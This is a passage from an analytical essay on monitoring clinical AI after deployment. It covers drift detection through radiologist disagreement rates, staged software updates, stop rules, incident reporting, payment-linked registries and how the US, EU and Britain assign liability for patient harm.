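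Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* reports that model drift follows changes in each radiology department's scanners and protocols, so drift is likely to differ between hospitals.

Serious harm is usually too rare to compare hospital by hospital, but disagreements between the AI and the radiologist are common enough to compare. Suppose they normally occur in 5% of scans, and a new scanner doubles the rate at one hospital. That hospital will have about 50 disagreements in 500 scans instead of 25, an increase that chance would almost never produce. In a pool of 10,000 scans that includes those 500, the total will rise only from 500 to 525, which is well within the usual variation. A registry should therefore pool its data to look for rare harms but also report disagreements separately for each hospital.

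Comparing hospitals with one another won't reveal an update that makes the software worse everywhere, because every hospital will still be close to the national average. To detect the decline, the registry has to compare the new version with the old one, or with care that does not use the software.

### Easier to withdraw, harder to notice

Software has an advantage over surgery because its uses can be logged automatically. When the first bile duct injuries from keyhole surgery were reported, nobody knew how many of the operations had been done. A supplier can also randomize an update by sending it to half of the patients or hospitals first. With 5,000 uses in each half, the supplier could reliably detect a rise in serious errors from 1% to 1.7%, according to the formula used earlier for bile duct injuries. It would need more uses if it randomized whole hospitals, because patients at the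 same hospital tend to be alike. Equipoise is also easier to maintain than it was for keyhole surgery, since few patients or doctors will insist on having the new version rather than the previous one.

A supplier can withdraw a bad version of its software everywhere within hours, whereas a recalled hip implant is already inside the patient. Switching software off can still cause trouble if the hospital has cut the staff who did the work before, or if its doctors are out of practice, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy centers.

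But central control also lets a fault reach every site at once, whereas keyhole surgery spread one surgeon at a time. Suppose hospitals use a tool 10,000 times a day, and an update harms one patient in 1,000. It would harm ten people a day, or 140 if nobody noticed for two weeks. Sending the update to 5% of hospitals first would reduce that to seven over the same period, although the fault might take longer to find with so few cases.

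Noticing harm from AI is the hardest part, because the harm usually looks like an error doctors already made before AI, such as a missed fracture or a late diagnosis. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experts' concern that software could misjudge a case's urgency without the attending doctor knowing. The American Medical Association (AMA) worries that a plausible recommendation may rest on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the doctor may be unable to check it. In either case, the record may show only that the patient got the wrong care.

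### Who keeps watching after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all of the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for them to oversee the software after launch. The summary omits the review's authors and journal, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen. The 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, covers similar topics, but nothing in the summary identifies it as the source.

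Yesil's conclusion that hospitals deploy AI without any formal system for keeping doctors involved goes further than the finding supports. A study may not mention a hospital's arrangements, especially one written soon after launch. Even if the 12 deployments were a random sample and none had such a system, as many as 22% of all deployments could still have one. The finding does fit the Epic sepsis case, in which no hospital had a duty to check the model.

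Monitoring also achieves little if nobody acts on the results, as the slow recall of the ASR hip showed. A hospital can reduce such delays by deciding in advance when it will switch off an AI tool. Under the practice parameter that ACR approved in 2026 with a society for imaging informatics, radiology facilities should define these stop rules and record which version of each AI tool they use.

For example, a hospital that expects its radiologists to disagree with the software on 5% of scans might pause the software if they disagree on 40 or more out of 500. If the underlying rate were still 5%, this rule would trigger less than 1% of the time, but it would trigger more than 90% of the time if the rate had doubled. The hospital would still need to find out whether the software or the radiologists had changed.

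*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that researchers have not yet settled which measures should trigger action. It also calls for ways to measure alert fatigue, over-reliance and loss of skill, which a count of disagreements would miss. The five radiology societies suggest a check that requires no outcome data, in which the hospital records what its scans look like when it accepts the software and retests the software if the scans change.

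An update is another reason to test again. In June 2026 the AMA said it would advocate yearly audits of the AI that insurers use to review care, plus an audit after any significant change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. The same schedule would make sense for the AI tools that doctors use.

### Incident reports

The duty to report problems to the FDA applies only to devices, and it is narrower for hospitals than for manufacturers. The Minnesota Medical Association (MMA, 2026) points out that no national policy or governance structure covers the many AI tools that are not legally devices. The Federal Trade Commission and the federal health department's civil rights office have some authority over AI, but the association considers it inadequate.

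Even a universal duty to report would miss harms that nobody recognizes. Agyei examines an algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients because it used the cost of care to estimate risk. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier and offered fewer of them extra help. Patients who never received the offer had nothing to report, and researchers could find the problem only by comparing large groups, as a registry allows.

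Incident reports are better at catching sudden, visible failures, such as software attaching one patient's result to another's record. One such report can justify stopping the tool, even if nobody has calculated a failure rate. For less obvious failures, investigators need to know how many times the tool was used, and that number is still missing for the TruDi navigation system.

In November 2026 the FDA was considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework, but it cannot extend its device rules to all AI in health care. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI systems, because a hospital can't easily find flaws in an opaque model. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

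AdvaMed's point is reasonable for a program that measures the length of a bone. But much of the evidence about a product's risk comes from monitoring it, and companies have tested few of these devices for their effect on patient outcomes. The FDA could require more monitoring at first and reduce it for products with good results.

Developers do know more about the model, as hospitals say, but they rarely know what happened to the patient. Each has information the other needs, but a hospital may fear a lawsuit if it shares, and a developer may regard its error rates as a trade secret. Agyei's framework, which Agyei presents as a proposal rather than existing law, would assign responsibility for investigating incidents, telling patients and arranging redress.

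European rules also rely mainly on manufacturers to monitor their products. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* cites the EU's Medical Device Regulation as the source of this duty. The regulation generally gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, while American manufacturers have 30 days for most reports. Britain strengthened its own rules for manufacturers in June 2025.

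For hospitals, the study cites two British documents, a standard for managing AI and a NICE framework for evidence. Both stress monitoring, but neither has the force of law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does require organizations that use high-risk AI to monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties and loosening how the act applies to medical devices.

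### Payment in return for evidence

Medicare got hospitals to record nearly every catheter heart valve in a registry by making it a condition of payment. It could do something similar for AI that it pays for separately, such as a program that finds strokes on scans. To be paid, the hospital would have to report each case to a registry, including the product version and the patient's outcome.

This would work for only a small part of clinical AI. Medicare doesn't pay separately for a note-writing assistant or a sepsis model that a hospital switches on in its record system, so it has no payment to withhold. It could instead make monitoring a condition of taking part in Medicare, but the penalty could then be exclusion from the whole program. The closest American arrangement so far may be the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which expects companies to collect data while clinicians use their devices in a Medicare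 program.

Alomar and Laplante want payers to create new billing codes and add-on payments so that AI is used more widely in surgery. A payment for each use would spread AI whether or not it helped, and would give hospitals a reason to use it on patients who don't need it. But Lunde lists misaligned financial incentives among the reasons so few AI devices have had rigorous trials. A temporary payment that depended on submitting data could cover some of the cost of finding out whether the AI helps.

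Alomar and Laplante also describe shared-risk contracts, in which the vendor absorbs part of the cost if the software misses agreed targets. A hospital can sign one without waiting for Medicare. The choice of target matters, because a vendor whose income depended on agreement between the AI and the radiologists would earn more when the radiologists stopped checking.

European health systems have experimented with conditional access. NICE can recommend a promising technology for use in the National Health Service while hospitals collect more evidence, and it did so in January 2025 for four AI programs that look for fractures on X-rays. Since 2020, Germany has allowed public health insurers to pay for some patient apps for a year, with a possible extension, while their manufacturers try to show that the apps work.

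The heart valve program's 14-year evidence condition and disputed volume rules illustrate the main objections. Small hospitals would also find it harder than large ones to collect AI data. An evidence condition for AI should therefore state what question the data must answer and when the condition will end. It should also cover new versions of the software, because evidence about a version from three years ago may no longer apply.

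### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

In the United States, a patient can sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, or the manufacturer for a defective product. Federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, but usually not those over devices cleared through 510(k), the route that nearly all authorized AI devices took. Courts may also have to decide whether software outside device review counts as a product.

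A developer can try to leave responsibility with the doctor. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

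Contracts also determine who pays for a lawsuit. Under an indemnification clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that AI vendors may resist broad indemnification clauses, particularly if they use a hospital's data to improve models for other clients. A hospital with little bargaining power may have to accept the risk of a fault it cannot find.

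The AMA addressed these problems in a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health care organizations. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians should not be held responsible for preventing AI from harming patients when they don't control how others build and deploy it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

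In November 2026 the AMA asked for federal and state laws along these lines:

| Party | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability if a product injures a patient although they used it as intended |
| Developers | Liability for injuries their products cause, adequate insurance, and disclosure of limitations and performance data |
| Hospitals, insurers and others that require a particular product | Responsibility for harmful errors that result from the required use |

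In the mammography experiment on automation bias, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, which supports part of this. The threat of lawsuits will not make doctors reliably catch such errors. The company that wrote the software and the hospital that required it can do more to prevent them.

The AMA represents the doctors it wants to shield from liability, and a broad shield would give them less reason to check the AI's output. A law could protect doctors who reviewed the case with the information they had, but not those who signed without reading. Automatic logs of whether a doctor opened the scan, and for how long, could help a court tell the difference, though many doctors would understandably dislike that much surveillance.

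Compulsory insurance would help a patient injured by the product of a small start-up with no money. Insurers might also demand performance data before setting a price, but high premiums could drive small companies out of the market. The disclosure requirement resembles the ruling in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* that a manufacturer must warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Since January 2026, California has required developers of public generative AI systems to disclose information about their training data, Medical Economics reports, but a hospital needs to know how often the product is wrong.

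In Britain, National Health Service patients normally claim against the hospital trust, not the individual doctor, so hospital doctors there need less protection from liability. The EU has concentrated on manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software as a product and can hold a manufacturer liable for a defect that an update introduces. To address vendor secrecy, it lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect when a case is so technical that the patient would have great difficulty proving one.

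Lawsuits are a slow way to discover that a product is dangerous. The ruling in Taylor came more than eight years after the operation. In that time, an AI supplier might have replaced its software dozens of times. Patients also have to suspect that AI was involved before they can sue over it, and their medical records may not show that it was.
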